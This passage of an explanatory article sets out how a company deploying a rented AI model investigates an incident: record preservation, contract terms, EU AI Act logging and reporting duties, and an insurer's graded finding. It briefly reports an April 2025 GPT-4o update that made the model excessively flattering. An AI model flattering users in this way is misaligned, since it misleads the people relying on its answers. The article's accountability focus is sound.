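The deployer should ask the provider to preserve the records before arguing about disclosure. Narrow questions are harder to refuse. The provider can answer "Which version served the call at 12:07:31 UTC with 6,412 input tokens?" in one line, while "Please explain why your model gave a false answer" could take weeks, and the provider may not know.

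Even a provider with every record may only be able to infer what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes, each seemingly beneficial, may have caused the problem together.

Whatever the provider answers, the report should present it as the provider's statement. Without model version attestation, the deployer can't verify it.

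### Contracts, and why providers refuse

There seems to be no published survey of what AI contracts grant an investigator. The Legal 500, which warned that they may not mention forensic cooperation, adds that agreements written for conventional data breaches may not settle who pays when a supplied component is at fault. It advises companies to look for terms on model integrity, compromised suppliers, and cooperation when an incident affects shared AI resources. The insurer's difficulties suggest some more specific terms:

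- **Preservation on notice.** Within a day of a written request, the provider stops deleting its records of the named calls.
- **Confirmation of version.** The provider states in writing which version and configuration served a call.
- **Notice of faults and changes,** including those that don't change the model's name.
- **Access to retired versions** for a few months, so that the deployer can finish its replays.
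- **Permission to pass the answers on** to a supervisor, a court or the affected customer.
- **A neutral examiner** for severe cases, who can inspect confidential records and report only the conclusion.

Providers have serious reasons to resist these requests. They have to protect trade secrets, other customers' data, and details that could help an attacker evade their filters. They may also have no text to hand over if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Requests cost money to answer, too. If one takes an engineer two days at $1,000 a day, the provider could absorb the $2,000 for the hypothetical insurer, which spends about $150,000 a year on the model. For a customer that pays $500 a month, the same request would use up a third of the yearly fees.

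Most of what a deployer needs concerns its own calls, such as the model version, the route a request took and a filter's decision, and these details reveal little about how the model works. Anthropic's postmortem of its 2025 faults gave misrouting rates to a fraction of a percent without disclosing any weights. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share findings that reflect badly on them. A refusal on grounds of secrecy may therefore protect the provider's reputation as much as its technology.

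I think secrecy is a good reason to withhold weights and training data from a customer, but a weak reason to withhold facts about that customer's own requests. Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised access to the deeper evidence, either at the developer's offices or through a special interface. They point to the tests that British and American government institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release. They reserve such access for severe incidents, and few providers would arrange it over a €200 payment.

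A contract clause cannot give the deployer records that the provider has already deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. An ordinary wrong answer doesn't breach those policies, so a deployer investigating one has to request the records within 30 days. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that investigators can extend, and longer storage where an agent handles money or does other risky tasks.

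### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act requires some record-keeping and reporting, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and postponed many of these duties.

A company that builds on a rented model can misread the Act's term "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, in which a "provider" includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. The insurer wrote its own assistant, so it would be both the provider and the deployer of that system. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. An insurer that bought a packaged assistant would normally be only a deployer. The table uses "system provider"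 for the company responsible for the whole application.

| Article | Who | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report a serious incident immediately to the system provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities |
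| 73 | System provider | Report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The insurer's 30-day deletion would be far too early for a high-risk system, but Article 12 wouldn't have guaranteed the insurer a useful log. The article describes what the records must make possible, such as identifying risks, and lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention prompts or retrieved passages.

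If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 also requires it to suspend its use of the system and tell the authority and the system provider or distributor. If the deployer can't reach the system provider after a serious incident, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the deployer.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

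- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The system provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so the first version can contain what the company observed and a later one can add what it reproduced and inferred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an unsettled question how the required information should vary between such stages.

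After reporting an incident, the system provider must investigate without delay. It must tell the authorities before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Replays on a copy would be safe, but experiments on the only live retrieval store might not be.

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the template has five main sections and is meant to give authorities across the EU comparable data.

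#### Start dates and exemptions

The logging and deployer duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't yet apply. The natural reading is that no report is due until those rules apply, though a company with a possible case should get legal advice.

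Many deployments will stay outside these duties after 2027:

- **Systems that aren't high-risk,** which probably includes most customer-service chatbots.
- **Systems already in service** before the relevant start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
- **Systems used only for** scientific research, defence or national security, or by individuals for private purposes.
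- **Systems outside the EU** whose output nobody uses there.

In insurance, the high-risk list in the Act's 2024 text covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't appear to cover an assistant that answers questions about household claims and makes goodwill payments. Even if it did, one wrong deadline and a €200 payment would be hard to classify as a serious incident.

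Financial firms must separately report major technology incidents under DORA. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, these firms would need to file an extra AI Act report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan decisions. An error that reached 94 customers probably isn't major under DORA, but the insurer should check the thresholds. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a personal data breach would matter if the assistant had shown one customer another's file, but it didn't.

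#### Getting evidence from the model's maker under the Act

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. The duty could improve many companies' position, but it takes effect with the other postponed duties and doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

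Unlike the company that suffered the incident, a national authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying model if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own reporting duty, whether or not a customer's application is high-risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the requirement to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Those reports go to the authorities, so a deployer may never see one about its own supplier.

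### The insurer's finding

The provider answers the insurer's letter on day 21. It confirms two calls with matching times and token counts, names the same model version as the insurer's log, and says it has no recorded fault for that day. It declines to share the route or its filter decisions, and says it didn't keep the text. The insurer then writes its finding, with the tests, hashes and chain of custody attached:

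1. **Observed:** On day 0 at 12:07 UTC, the assistant told the customer that she had 90 days to file a claim. Her policy allowed 30. It also requested a goodwill payment of €200, which she received.
2. **Observed:** The request that our application sent to the model contained one passage with the wrong deadline and two with the right one. We rebuilt this text, and its hash matches the one logged at the time.
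3. **Reproduced:** The model version named in our log gave an overlong deadline in 14 of 40 replays with the wrong passage, and in 1 of 40 without it.
4. **Inferred, high confidence:** The wrong passage caused the wrong answer.
5. **Inferred, medium confidence:** An editor copied the passage from another page by mistake. We found no sign of an attack, but can't exclude a deliberate edit.
6. **Reproduced:** The payment passed because a manager had raised the limit from €50 to €200. The same check refuses it under the old limit.
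7. **Excluded as a likely cause:** The model rarely, if ever, gives an overlong deadline when it receives no documents.
8. **Stated by the provider, not verified:** The named version served both calls, and no known fault affected them.
9. **Out of reach:** We don't know why the model followed the wrong passage despite the two correct ones, or what the provider's filters did.

The customer gets a shorter letter saying that the assistant's answer was wrong, that the insurer will treat her claim as on time, and that she can keep the €200. The insurer can decide all of this without an answer to the ninth point.
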